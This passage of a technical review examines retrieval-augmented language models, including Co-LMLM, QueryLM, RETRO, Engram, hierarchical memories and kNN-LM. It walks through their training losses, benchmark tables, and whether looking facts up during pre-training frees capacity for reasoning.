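To make these vectors useful for search, the training data pairs each marked fact with a question that it answers, such as "When was Dante Alighieri born?". The questions never appear in the document itself. They serve only in a second loss term, which for each fact is

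ℓ = −log [exp(f·q / τ) / Σₖ exp(f·qₖ / τ)]

The vector f is the model's state at the fact's marker, and q is its state at the end of the matching question. Both have length one, so their dot product f·q is at most 1. The sum runs over all the questions in the training batch, including the matching one, and τ is a constant, 0.07.

If f·q is 0.8 and 100 unrelated questions each score 0.3, the fraction is about 0.93 and the loss is close to zero. If the unrelated questions each score 0.6, the fraction falls to about 0.15 and the loss rises to 1.9, so training pushes their vectors away from the fact's vector. A mirror-image term compares each question with its own fact and with unrelated facts. Training minimises the masked next-token loss plus a quarter of this contrastive loss. Two sentences that state Dante's birth date in different words should have similar questions, so the contrastive loss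 should pull their vectors together.

Feldman and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to annotate 60,000 documents, then trained two small models to imitate it, one to mark the facts and the other to write the questions. In a check of 790 annotations, 76% were fully correct, and the markers covered 97% of the facts in the text. Some of the errors can leak facts into the weights, for instance when a question contains information that appears only later in the document.

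This table compares models with about 360 million parameters trained on the same Wikipedia text. Feldman and colleagues rebuilt LMLM with better annotations for this comparison. SimpleQA is a set of deliberately difficult short-answer questions. All scores are percentages.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
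| LMLM, rebuilt | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| Co-LMLM, lookups blocked | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 27.4 | 18.7 |

With lookups blocked, Co-LMLM still beat the ordinary model on FactScore, and both scored close to zero on SimpleQA. Co-LMLM scored lower on the other three tests. The gap was clearer for a version trained on 90 billion tokens of web text, which gave it more to memorise. Without lookups, it answered 9.2% of the TriviaQA questions, about half the ordinary model's 18.6%.

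The web-trained Co-LMLM scored 21.7% on SimpleQA, which Feldman and colleagues note is higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's score. But SimpleQA is meant to measure what a model has stored, and Co-LMLM is a small model with a database, while Sonnet 4.5 is a large model without one. The comparison with RAG is again more useful. An ordinary model with the same web training, given four Wikipedia passages per question, scored higher than Co-LMLM on TriviaQA (42.5% against 36.9%) and T-REx (86.4% against 54.5%), and lower on PopQA (33.9% against 50.6%) and SimpleQA (15.3% against 21.7%). Giving Co-LMLM the passages as well produced the best SimpleQA score, 27.8%.

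Querying with a vector was also faster and more accurate than querying in words. A variant that wrote out a question of about 13 tokens took 28.6 milliseconds to form each query, compared with 2.2 for Co-LMLM, and answered only 15.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly. People can't read a vector query, but they can read the retrieved text, which comes with its source document.

The model had more trouble knowing when to search than using the results. Forcing a search before each answer raised the web-trained model's TriviaQA score from 36.9% to 43.3%. In a sample of 45 wrong answers on PopQA, the model retrieved the wrong information in 32 cases, failed to search for the right fact in 12, and misused a correct result in one. In one case of wrong retrieval, the model was asked who wrote *Rage* and retrieved Bob Woodward, who wrote a book with that title, but the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman.

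Co-LMLM brings back a problem that REALM had. The database keys come from the language model's own weights, so any later fine-tuning makes them out of date. Feldman and colleagues leave open how to adapt the index after post-training, which developers normally do a lot of.

### QueryLM: searching the web in plain text

LMLM and Co-LMLM both depend on a database built by annotating text. *Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) trains QueryLM, a model that writes ordinary search queries and reads a few sentences of web text in return. Any search engine can supply the results, so developers can switch engines without changing the model.

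QueryLM can also search at more kinds of points in a text. LMLM's lookups come just before a value such as "May 1265", while QueryLM's training text may contain a search right after the name "Dante Alighieri", or before the original title of his masterwork when the sentence naming him is much earlier in the text.

GLM-5.2, a large model, first annotated 10,000 Wikipedia articles in two passes. In the first pass, it read the whole article and chose where a search would help. In the second, it wrote each query using only the 1,600 characters before that point. This reduces the risk that the query contains its own answer, and it matches how a model later generates text, with only the preceding text available. Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, on these articles to annotate the full corpus.

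The annotator reads each document once and gives, at every position, the probability that a search comes next:

πᵢ = Pr(query marker | x₁, …, xᵢ)

Here x₁ to xᵢ are the tokens so far. At each position where πᵢ is at least 0.05 and the last insertion is at least 40 characters back, the annotator writes a query of up to 24 tokens. The threshold is deliberately low, so that a position can get a query even if the annotator would usually carry on without searching, as with a probability of 0.2 after "Dante Alighieri was born in". Toolformer chose its insertion points in much the same way.

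A program then runs each query through BM25 over Sphere, a public collection of 134 million web documents. It takes the ten best passages and keeps the sentences that share the most word stems with the query, up to about 400 characters for the Wikipedia corpus and 800 for web text. Finally, it compares the result with the next 260 characters of the document, using a word-overlap score:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the result + words in the continuation)

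Ponkshe and colleagues keep the search if the score is at least 0.1. A 60-word result and a 40-word continuation need five shared words to reach that score.

Because of this last filter, the model trains mostly on searches that helped, so it gets little practice at ignoring useless results. The filter also favours results that resemble the text that follows, so copies of the training document would pass easily. For the 10,000 seed articles, the team removed passages that shared 35% or more of their three-word runs with the article, but they describe no such step for the main corpus. Some training searches may therefore return the answer in the document's own words, as RETRO's neighbours sometimes did.

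The training loss masks the results, as in LMLM:

L(θ) = −Σₜ 1[t ∉ R] log p(x̃ₜ | x̃₁, …, x̃ₜ₋₁; θ)

The sequence x̃ is the document with its searches inserted, and R is the set of positions that hold search results and their markers. The term 1[t ∉ R] equals 1 outside those positions and 0 inside them, so the model is trained on the document, the queries and the decision to search. Unlike an LMLM result, a QueryLM result is a handful of sentences that may not contain 1265. When it doesn't, the full loss applies to the year, and training pushes the model to memorise it as usual.

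### The cost in training tokens

If an annotator adds A searches of ℓ tokens each to a corpus of D tokens, the training text grows to D + Aℓ tokens. DCLM-Edu, the filtered web corpus, grew from 65 billion tokens to about 102 billion, and Wikipedia grew from 4.0 billion to 8.4 billion. The annotator also has to read the whole corpus and write every query, but developers can reuse its output for every model they train.

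Ponkshe and colleagues trained four QueryLM models, one with 360 million parameters on Wikipedia and three with 400 million, 1.4 billion and 3.3 billion parameters on DCLM-Edu. The last three counts exclude some embedding tables, and the largest model has 5.5 billion parameters in total. Each QueryLM has a baseline, an ordinary model with the same architecture trained on plain text using the same amount of computation. At the largest size, QueryLM processed 99.8 billion tokens, 64.0 billion of them from documents. The baseline's 99.8 billion tokens all came from documents, but about 35 billion were repeats.

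Matching the compute this way makes the test fair to ordinary pre-training, where the model trains on more text instead of practicing search. The pre-training runs on DCLM-Edu took 2,240 GPU-hours in total, not counting annotation.

### Before and after fine-tuning

The main test's scores are percentages averaged over eight sets of questions. Four sets ask for single facts and four are multi-hop, requiring the model to combine facts from different places. Both models search the web through Tavily, a commercial service. Ponkshe and colleagues tested the models straight after pre-training and after fine-tuning on either a standard or a search-heavy mixture of data. The standard mixture resembles the one used for Olmo 3, an open model, and includes some search examples. The search-heavy mixture has about 53,000 conversations, 21% of which went through the team's own search annotator.

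| Parameters | Ordinary, no fine-tuning | QueryLM, no fine-tuning | Ordinary, standard mixture | QueryLM, standard mixture | Ordinary, search-heavy | QueryLM, search-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 7.5 | 24.8 | 16.5 | 22.2 | 22.4 | 26.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 18.6 | 30.3 | 20.4 | 27.8 | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| 3.3 billion | 23.9 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 39.4 |

QueryLM leads in every pairing. The 1.4-billion-parameter version also roughly matches the 3.3-billion-parameter baseline after fine-tuning, with about a fifth of the training computation.

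The large leads before fine-tuning are weak evidence for the value of early search, because the ordinary model had not been trained on search results in this format. Its input included four worked examples, along with QueryLM's queries and the results they returned, but it still did not use them well. A 400-million-parameter baseline with extra training answered 11.5% of the questions with no external text and only 8.6% when it also received results from Wikipedia.

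After the search-heavy fine-tuning, the leads shrink to between 2.5 and 3.8 points, though the scoring method changes between the stages, so their sizes are only roughly comparable. The fine-tuning was very short. For the DCLM-Edu models, it consisted of 33 weight updates on 35 million tokens, compared with the 100 billion tokens that the largest QueryLM processed in pre-training. It taught searches in the format and style that QueryLM had already been trained on, and it did not use reinforcement learning, which Search-R1 has used to teach finished models to search. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude only that the fine-tuning they tested does not fully recover the benefit.

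QueryLM's lead at 3.3 billion parameters depends on how the models are tested. When they were allowed one search per question and an answer counted as correct if it contained the right string, the fine-tuned QueryLM scored 36.9% and the fine-tuned ordinary model scored 36.8%.

To find the source of QueryLM's lead, Ponkshe and colleagues replaced each model's queries with those of a much stronger model, Qwen3-30B. The ordinary models gained more from this than QueryLM did, which suggests that QueryLM had been writing better queries. When both used Qwen3-30B's queries, QueryLM still answered more questions correctly at 400 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but the ordinary model did better at 3.3 billion. The team suggests this is because larger models have stronger stored knowledge and are better at reasoning over text in their input. One reversal in one set of runs is weak evidence, but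 it gives some reason to doubt that the method would help models hundreds of times larger.

### Uneven comparisons

The paper's opening figure compares QueryLM with well-known open models. The 400-million-parameter QueryLM scores 24.8% with web search, slightly above the 23.6% that SmolLM3-3B scores from memory after about 6,700 times as much pre-training computation. Without search, QueryLM scores 8.8%. The comparison shows how much search can help a small model, which was already clear from ordinary RAG. A fair comparison would let SmolLM3-3B search too.

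The same problem affects one result on FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts. Before fine-tuning, at the smallest size, QueryLM scored 21.8% with search and the ordinary model scored 5.8% without it. After the search-heavy fine-tuning, when both could search, their scores were within about 1.5 points of each other at every size.

The comparison with the fact databases also depends on the search engine. With Tavily, QueryLM scores 27.7%, against 19.1% for Co-LMLM. With BM25 over the same kinds of text that fill Co-LMLM's database, QueryLM scores 19.8%, about the same as Co-LMLM. These scores are averages, and the models differ more on individual benchmarks. Co-LMLM is far better on PopQA (30.4% against 18.3%), whose questions come from triplets like those in LMLM's database, while QueryLM is far better on HotpotQA (18.2% against 8.4%), which requires combining facts from several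 articles.

### Following evidence that contradicts the weights

If QueryLM relies more on what it reads, it should change its answer when the evidence changes. Ponkshe and colleagues took 1,000 facts from the training documents and had another model rewrite the supporting passage for each, so that it backed a plausible wrong value. One altered passage gives Albert Einstein's birth year as 1889 instead of 1879. They then measured

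margin = log P(original value) − log P(false value)

A positive margin means that the model prefers the truth. After the search-heavy fine-tuning, the false passage moved the 3.3-billion-parameter QueryLM to an average margin of −0.93 and the ordinary model to −0.57. In probability terms, QueryLM favoured the false value by a factor of about 2.5 and the ordinary model by about 1.8. The difference was larger at 1.4 billion parameters, where QueryLM's margin was −1.47 and the ordinary model's was −0.82. QueryLM also moved further towards the truth when the passage supported it.

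The passage's position may explain part of this. In tests before fine-tuning, when the passage came at the start of the ordinary model's input instead of in the middle of a sentence, that model followed the false evidence at least as closely as QueryLM did.

Following search results helps a model when its weights are out of date but hurts it when the results are false. The overlap filter removed most bad results during QueryLM's training, so the model had little need to learn to discount them. On FreshQA questions that rest on a false assumption, the fine-tuned QueryLM scored lower than the ordinary model at all three sizes, for example 3.2% against 5.6% at the largest. There were too few such questions for any one of these differences to mean much.

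### Closed-book scores and general ability

QueryLM scores lower than the ordinary models when it cannot search, but the size of the gap depends on when the team measured it. The scores are closed-book averages, in percent, on the same eight question sets. The 400-million-parameter models here are versions with about ten times the usual training.

| Parameters | Ordinary, no fine-tuning | QueryLM, no fine-tuning | Ordinary, search-heavy | QueryLM, search-heavy |
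|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 11.5 | 10.9 | 13.8 | 8.9 |
| 1.4 billion | 15.2 | 13.5 | 17.7 | 8.1 |
| 3.3 billion | 16.7 | 14.6 | 15.4 | 5.0 |

Ponkshe and colleagues interpret the lower scores as a sign that search has replaced much of the memorisation. The figures before fine-tuning support only a weaker version of this claim. At 3.3 billion parameters, QueryLM kept 87% of the ordinary model's score, and some of the shortfall must come from having read fewer documents. The drop to 5.0% came after 33 weight updates, which could hardly have erased that many facts. More likely, QueryLM learned during fine-tuning to search before answering and does badly when it can't.

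By this measure, LMLM and Co-LMLM moved more knowledge out of their weights than QueryLM. An experiment on the 360-million-parameter Wikipedia models suggests why. The team trained one version on "oracle" search results, which were summaries of the training document itself and always contained the answer. Without search results, that version predicted new text much worse than the ordinary model, with a perplexity of 10.17 against 7.57. The normal QueryLM reached 7.96. So a model stores less knowledge in its weights when the search results reliably contain what it needs. But the oracle version was also worse at answering questions from real search results, because it had only seen perfect ones.

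Before fine-tuning, QueryLM scored slightly lower than the baselines on eight tests of general language understanding and common sense, taken without search. The gaps were 1.9, 1.1 and 2.5 points, from the smallest model to the largest. After the search-heavy fine-tuning, QueryLM was comparable to the baselines, differing by −1.4, +0.5 and −0.7 points. Fine-tuning on the standard mixture closed less of the gap, and the largest QueryLM remained 2.2 points behind.

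### Shorter results and fewer searches

The method's main drawback is the extra tokens, so Ponkshe and colleagues tried using fewer of them in the Wikipedia models. Compute is relative to the ordinary model, and the last two columns show the percentage of questions answered correctly with search.

| Version | Searches per document | Training compute | Single-fact questions | Multi-hop questions |
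|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard QueryLM | 8.2 | 1.04 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| Results cut to 50 characters | 3.8 | 0.55 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Best two searches per document | 2.0 | 0.57 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary model, closed-book | none | 1.00 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

Both shortcuts nearly halve the computation but lose most of the multi-hop ability, though all of these models are weak. Results cut to 50 characters can hold a date or a name but not the surrounding explanation, which is probably why performance on single-fact questions dropped less.

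The version with two searches did better at a larger scale. The team trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model this way with the same total computation as the others, so it could read more documents. After the standard fine-tuning, it scored 32.5% on the eight question sets, against 33.7% for the full QueryLM and 27.5% for the ordinary model. Before fine-tuning, it scored 55.9% on general ability, almost the same as the ordinary model's 56.0%. Two well-chosen searches per document therefore kept about four-fifths of the gain on questions and avoided the loss in general ability.

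## Does looking facts up in training leave more capacity for reasoning?

At best, QueryLM matched the general ability of an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation, but the argument for early retrieval implies two further results. If a database removes the reward for memorising (premise 3), a model trained with one should recall fewer facts than an ordinary model when both work from their weights alone. If the freed capacity goes to reasoning (premise 4), the model should also do better on reasoning tests than an ordinary model of the same size and training computation. If recall were worse but reasoning no better, the model's weights would hold fewer facts with no benefit in return.

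### RETRO with retrieval switched off

The first evidence is awkward for premise 3. Borgeaud and colleagues tested their RETRO models with retrieval switched off, so that the decoder worked alone, and compared them with the ordinary models that have the same decoders. These are the results for the smallest and largest sizes:

| Test | Ordinary, smallest | RETRO off, smallest | Ordinary, largest | RETRO off, largest |
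|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 web text (bits per byte) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| New Wikipedia articles (bits per byte) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Wikitext103 (perplexity) | 25.62 | 25.88 | 10.65 | 10.40 |
| LAMBADA (% of last words right) | 42 | 47 | 69 | 70 |

The C4 scores are also identical at the two sizes in between. If the database had replaced much of what the decoder memorizes, the decoder should have done noticeably worse without it.

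Average loss is not very sensitive to forgotten facts, though, because names and dates make up a small share of tokens. If a model's loss rose by one nat on 1% of tokens, its average loss would rise by only 0.004 bits per byte, assuming about four bytes per token, and rounding could hide that. Closed-book questions would be a more sensitive test, but Borgeaud and colleagues did not report RETRO's closed-book score.

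Even so, RETRO's weights seem to have kept most of what an ordinary model's weights hold, probably because the neighbours helped so little during training. The largest model trained with a database of 600 billion tokens. In later tests on C4, retrieving from 360 billion tokens lowered its loss from 0.78 to 0.74, and retrieving from 900 billion lowered it to 0.71. The training database was between these sizes, so it probably cut the loss by 5% to 9%, and the rest of the prediction still depended on the weights.

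The effect is small because RETRO's fixed search rule often returns neighbours that lack the fact the model needs next, so the model still benefits from keeping its own knowledge.

When Borgeaud and colleagues added retrieval to already trained models and let all the weights continue training, the models got worse with retrieval switched off, so the researchers froze the original weights. They did not test whether retrieval had displaced facts or something else.

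The LAMBADA scores are the only ones in the table that support premise 4. The test requires following a whole passage to predict its last word, and RETRO with retrieval off beat the ordinary model at all four sizes. At the smallest size, retrieval raised the score from 42% to 52%, and half of that gain remained when retrieval was turned off. This could mean that training with retrieval made the decoder better at following a passage. But the advantage with retrieval off shrinks to one point at the largest size, and the NVIDIA reproduction found no consistent gain on LAMBADA even with retrieval on.

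### Lookups that supply the exact fact

Models that write their own queries test premise 3 better because their lookups are more likely to return what they need. LMLM, whose lookups supply the exact fact, moved more knowledge out of its weights than QueryLM did. Training therefore seems to stop rewarding memorisation only to the extent that lookups reliably supply what the model is about to predict.

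But neither Zhao and colleagues nor Ponkshe and colleagues found a gain in general ability in exchange.

One possible reason is that the ordinary model never stored most of the database's facts in its weights. LMLM's database holds 54.6 million facts. At roughly 10 bits per fact and 2 bits per parameter, storing them all would take about 270 million parameters, or most of the largest LMLM's 382 million. But the ordinary model of that size answered only 23% of the PopQA questions about obscure entities, so it had probably stored a small fraction of the facts. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, reaching 2 bits per parameter took about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and most facts in Wikipedia appear far less often. If the ordinary model stored few of the rare facts, looking them up improves answers about them but frees little space.

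The tests may also have been too easy or too coarse to detect a gain. They mostly cover language understanding and common sense, and models this small can't solve hard mathematics or programming problems however they use their capacity.

### Engram: looking up phrases inside the network

The best evidence that lookup can help reasoning comes from a system with no external database. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a system from DeepSeek and Peking University that puts a large table of vectors inside a language model. The table is part of the weights and is trained on the same next-token loss as the rest of the model, so anything it stores is still parametric memory. But the network can read the table directly instead of reconstructing the information through several layers of computation.

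Cheng and colleagues illustrate the cost of reconstruction with an example from earlier research. As a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales", its first layers represent the last word as a country, the fourth layer represents a royal title, and only the sixth identifies Diana. Engram is meant to make this a single step:

1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens at the current position, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
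2. A hash function, which is a fixed formula that turns any input into a row number, picks a row of the table for each. There are about 10 billion possible pairs of tokens and far more triples, so different phrases have to share rows. Engram uses eight hash functions, because two phrases are unlikely to collide in all eight.
3. It joins the rows into one vector and multiplies the result by a gate between 0 and 1.
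4. It adds the gated vector to the network's state at that position.

The gate lets the network ignore a vector that doesn't fit the context:

α = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h is the network's current state, k is a vector computed from the retrieved rows, d is the number of entries in each vector (2,560), and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Engram first rescales both vectors so that their entries have a typical size of 1. This makes the gate very sensitive to the cosine similarity between them. The gate is about 0.93 when the similarity is 0.05 and about 0.07 when it is −0.05.

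Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, a common design that contains many subnetworks, or experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters in total, used 3.8 billion per token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. To make room for a 5.7-billion-parameter table, the Engram model had 55 experts to choose from instead of 72. A third model had the same 55 experts and a table of 18.5 billion parameters. The scores are percentages:

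| Test | No table | 5.7-billion table | 18.5-billion table |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |

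With size and computation held equal, the smaller table helped reasoning more than factual recall, which is the kind of result premise 4 predicts. Some of the gains are small, however. A three-point gain on HumanEval is about five of its 164 problems. The larger table did no better than the smaller one on MATH and did worse on HumanEval, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to too little training.

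The Engram paper attributes the reasoning gains to depth. When the two 27-billion-parameter models read names, the fifth layer of the Engram model most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the other model, so Engram seemed to recognise names earlier and leave more layers for further work. This was measured at the last token of each name, where a table of phrases should help most, so it may not hold for text in general. The explanation also suggests a different mechanism from the argument for early retrieval, which says that storing fewer facts frees space in the weights. Engram instead stores phrases in the weights and saves steps of computation.

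Another possible explanation is that the experts the table replaced were adding little. If so, another good use of the same parameters might also have raised scores across the board. The best allocation gave the table 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive on any given token, and giving it much more made the model worse.

Switching off the table had a much larger effect than switching off RETRO's retrieval. The model kept 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests (29% on TriviaQA), but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. The table had evidently become the model's main way of recalling facts. Removing a component that the network has always relied on can also disrupt it in unrelated ways, so Cheng and colleagues concentrated on these two kinds of test. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the model's reasoning depends on the table.

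A RETRO-like system might not get the same benefit. Engram adds a ready-made vector to the network's state with almost no computation, while RETRO has to encode its retrieved neighbours and then attend to them, which uses some of the computation that retrieval is supposed to free.

### Apple's memories sorted by topic

Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, tested a similar idea at Apple with larger blocks of weights. They divided 3.2 billion documents into 16 groups by embedding, split each group into 16 smaller ones, and so on for four levels. Each group has its own weights. To process a document, the model loads the weights for that document's groups and attaches them to a small core model that is always in use.

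Each memory block trains only on similar documents, so unrelated text cannot overwrite what it has learned. The memories helped most with rare facts. A core model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 17% without memories and 83% with them when tested on the atomic numbers of the elements that appear least often in the training data. Cutting off access to the best-matching sixteenth of the memory bank lowered a smaller model's accuracy across all elements from 70% to 20%.

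To see how training with topic-specific memory blocks affected the core, Pouransari and colleagues replaced those blocks with one generic block for every document. The 410-million-parameter core then scored 55.5% on six tests of reading comprehension and common sense, compared with 53.2% for an ordinary model trained on the same number of tokens. They suggest that the memories had taken over storing rare knowledge, so the core could do better at common tasks.

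The comparison isn't quite equal, because the generic block added 50 million parameters. Judging by how ordinary models improve with size, those parameters would account for a little under one point of the 2.3-point gain. The core also showed no measurable loss of specific knowledge, scoring 41.8% on tests of it with the generic block, against 41.1% for the ordinary model. Its advantage on common tasks therefore appeared without the drop in recall expected under premise 3, and may have come from something other than freed space.

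A 160-million-parameter model also did better when it first trained normally and received memories halfway through than when it had them from the start (47.9% against 46.6% on the common tasks, with the generic block). Pouransari and colleagues call the evidence about the core preliminary and leave the core's reasoning to future work.

None of these experiments settles premise 4. Engram's developers measured reasoning directly but used no database, Apple's team did not test mathematics or programming, and QueryLM's tests without search mostly covered understanding and common sense. A decisive test would take a model pre-trained to look up facts and large enough to solve hard problems, and compare it on those problems with an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation. Both models would need to work without retrieval, because a database could supply worked solutions.

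### Why a lower loss need not mean better reasoning

Early retrieval lowers a model's loss, but this is weaker evidence of broad improvement than it would be in an ordinary model, where lower loss usually goes along with better abilities of every kind.

The clearest example comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model on eight GPUs to match the loss of OpenAI's GPT-2 as quickly as possible. In October 2026, Brunborg cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 (*N-gram hinted language modeling*). He used the idle CPUs to build a table from 37 billion tokens of training text, recording which tokens follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common next tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

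The hints greatly reduce loss on passages that appear elsewhere. On excerpts from *Moby-Dick*, *The Merchant of Venice* and similar texts, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 nats, and Brunborg's has 0.03 to 0.19. Each of these passages occurs only one to five times in the 37 billion tokens, so the model probably never trained on them. Most of the overall gain, however, comes from stock phrases, such as those in birthday wishes and advertisements. The contest measures only loss, so the record doesn't show whether the hints improve reasoning. A network that needed a sixth of the training time to reach the same loss has probably learned less itself.

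For example, suppose a model has an average loss of 2 nats over 1,000 tokens. If hints reduce the loss on 50 tokens of familiar phrases from 3 nats to 0.1, the total falls by 145 nats, or about 7%. If the model instead gets better at arithmetic, and its loss on five tokens that state the results of sums falls from 2 nats to 1, the total falls by 5 nats, or 0.25%. The improvement on familiar phrases is 29 times as large, but only the improvement in arithmetic would help on a mathematics test.

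Models with the same loss can also differ in ability, so comparing losses can understate how much lookup helps. Cheng and colleagues stopped training one copy of their Engram model early, when its loss matched that of the fully trained model without a lookup table. After both had the same extra training on long documents, the Engram model scored 87.2% on a test of tracking variables through a long text, and the other scored 77.0%.

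*Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) found the opposite for kNN-LM, which mixes a finished model's predictions with the tokens that followed similar contexts in a database. Geng and colleagues attached it to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using one database of 610 million tokens of general text and another of 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. When the database matched the test text, perplexity fell for all three models. Llama 2's went from 10.63 to 9.74 on Wikipedia text and from 7.90 to 7.23 on textbooks.

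The models also did slightly better on simple tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, but they mostly got slightly worse at reasoning. Llama 2's score on GSM8K fell from 14.8% to 12.1% with the general database and to 13.5% with the textbooks. Many of the changes in reasoning scores were well under a point, and the larger ones were mostly losses, though Llama 2 gained 1.4 points on BBH with the general database.

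In one failure, the model alone correctly answered 11 when asked how many instruments there are among three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, but the combined system answered 10. The database had retrieved text that also led up to a number, including textbook passages about the shortest route between several points. These passages were similar to the question in form but irrelevant to the sum.

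Better search would help only partly. Geng and colleagues built databases that contained the test questions and their answers, so the right answer was always among the neighbours. On HotpotQA's multi-hop questions, perplexity fell from 158 to 8, but accuracy rose only from 25% to 50%.

This is strong evidence that lower perplexity can overstate a retrieval system's abilities, but it is weak evidence against premise 4, because kNN-LM leaves the model's weights unchanged and so cannot free any capacity in them. The databases were also small compared with RETRO's.

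### Which training text reasoning depends on

Whether retrieval during pre-training helps or harms reasoning also depends on what models learn reasoning from. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, to their training documents. For each model, they used 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones on arithmetic, slopes and linear equations.

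Their method estimates how much the probability of an answer would change if a document x had counted for slightly more in training:

influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

L is the model's loss on the document, θ represents its weights, and f is the log-probability of the answer. H is a matrix describing how the total training loss curves around the current weights. Reading from the right, ∇L is the direction in which training on the document moves the weights, H⁻¹ adjusts this movement for the curvature, and ∇f converts the adjusted movement into a change in the answer's log-probability. Doing this for all the training data would take about as much computation per question as pre-training itself, so the team used a sample of 5 million documents.

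For factual questions, the most influential documents often stated the answer, which appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger model's. For mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared there, even when it was somewhere in the sample. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many mathematical questions of the same type, and they often showed a method in formulas or code. Each document also had less influence on a mathematical answer than on a factual one.

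This supports part of the case for moving facts out of the weights. If models learn facts and methods largely from different documents, a model could lose many facts and still be able to solve equations. But it also strengthens the worry that RETRO deprives the model of practice in reasoning, because the neighbours it retrieves can include worked solutions. LMLM looks safer for reasoning because it moves only names, dates and other specific values out of the weights, so the model still has to learn the methods.

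The evidence is limited because influence scores are approximations and the questions covered only simple mathematics. Ruis and colleagues did check the method on a smaller scale. Removing the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

Models may also benefit from looking up methods when they answer questions. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, found that retrieving ordinary documents gave reasoning models little benefit and sometimes made them worse. They then built a database of 32 million short procedures, extracted from other models' step-by-step solutions. Each entry pairs a small question with a summary of how to solve it. On six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, retrieving these procedures raised accuracy by 19.5% on average over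 no retrieval, and by 8.9% over a baseline that made the same number of attempts without retrieval.

Wu and colleagues did this with finished models and no further training, so for reasoning, what the database contains may matter more than whether the model had access to one during pre-training.

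## Retrieval and search added after pre-training

Like Wu and colleagues' experiments, most retrieval systems in use start from a model that has completed ordinary pre-training. Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged, while others fine-tune it to make better use of retrieved passages or train it to run searches itself.

### Retrieval without any training

kNN-LM changes only the final step of prediction. To set it up, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a finished model over a collection of text. At every position, they saved the network's internal vector for the words so far, together with the token that came next. When the model has to predict a new token, a program takes the network's current vector, f(x), finds the 1,024 closest saved vectors, and builds a second forecast from the tokens stored with them:

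p_kNN(y | x) ∝ Σ exp(−d(kᵢ, f(x)))

The sum runs over the neighbours whose stored token is y. The vector kᵢ belongs to neighbour i, d is the squared distance between two vectors, and ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that they sum to one. It then mixes this forecast with the model's own, p_LM:

p(y | x) = λ × p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) × p_LM(y | x)

Suppose a model predicting Dante's birth year gives "1265" a probability of 0.001 and, for simplicity, retrieves only three neighbours. Two come from pages about Dante and are stored with "1265", at distances 1 and 2. The third comes from a page about Petrarch and is stored with "1304", at distance 3. The three e^(−distance) terms are 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05, so p_kNN gives "1265" a probability of about 0.91. With λ at 0.25, the mixture gives "1265" a probability of 0.25 × 0.91 + 0.75 × 0.001, or about 0.23, and the loss falls from 6.9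 nats to 1.5.

The same λ applies to every token, so bad neighbours make the prediction somewhat worse. If the model alone gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and no neighbour has that token, the combined probability drops to 0.675.

Khandelwal and colleagues found that a λ of 0.25 worked best on Wikitext103, lowering perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 even though the saved text was only the model's own training data. Changing the saved text can adapt a model to a new subject. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books, which fell to 20.47 when the researchers attached a database of books. A model trained on books from the start had a perplexity of 11.89, so the database closed much of the gap.

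*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55% of kNN-LM's gain without retrieval, by combining predictions from two of the network's internal vectors.

Placing passages in the prompt also leaves the weights unchanged, but the whole network processes the retrieved text, so it can compare a passage with the question. The result depends heavily on the search. Assistants that search the web usually rewrite the user's prompt into several queries. Rijo cites an analysis by the company Peec AI of 5 million such queries from April 2026, in which ChatGPT ran about 2.1 searches per prompt and Gemini 3 roughly nine.

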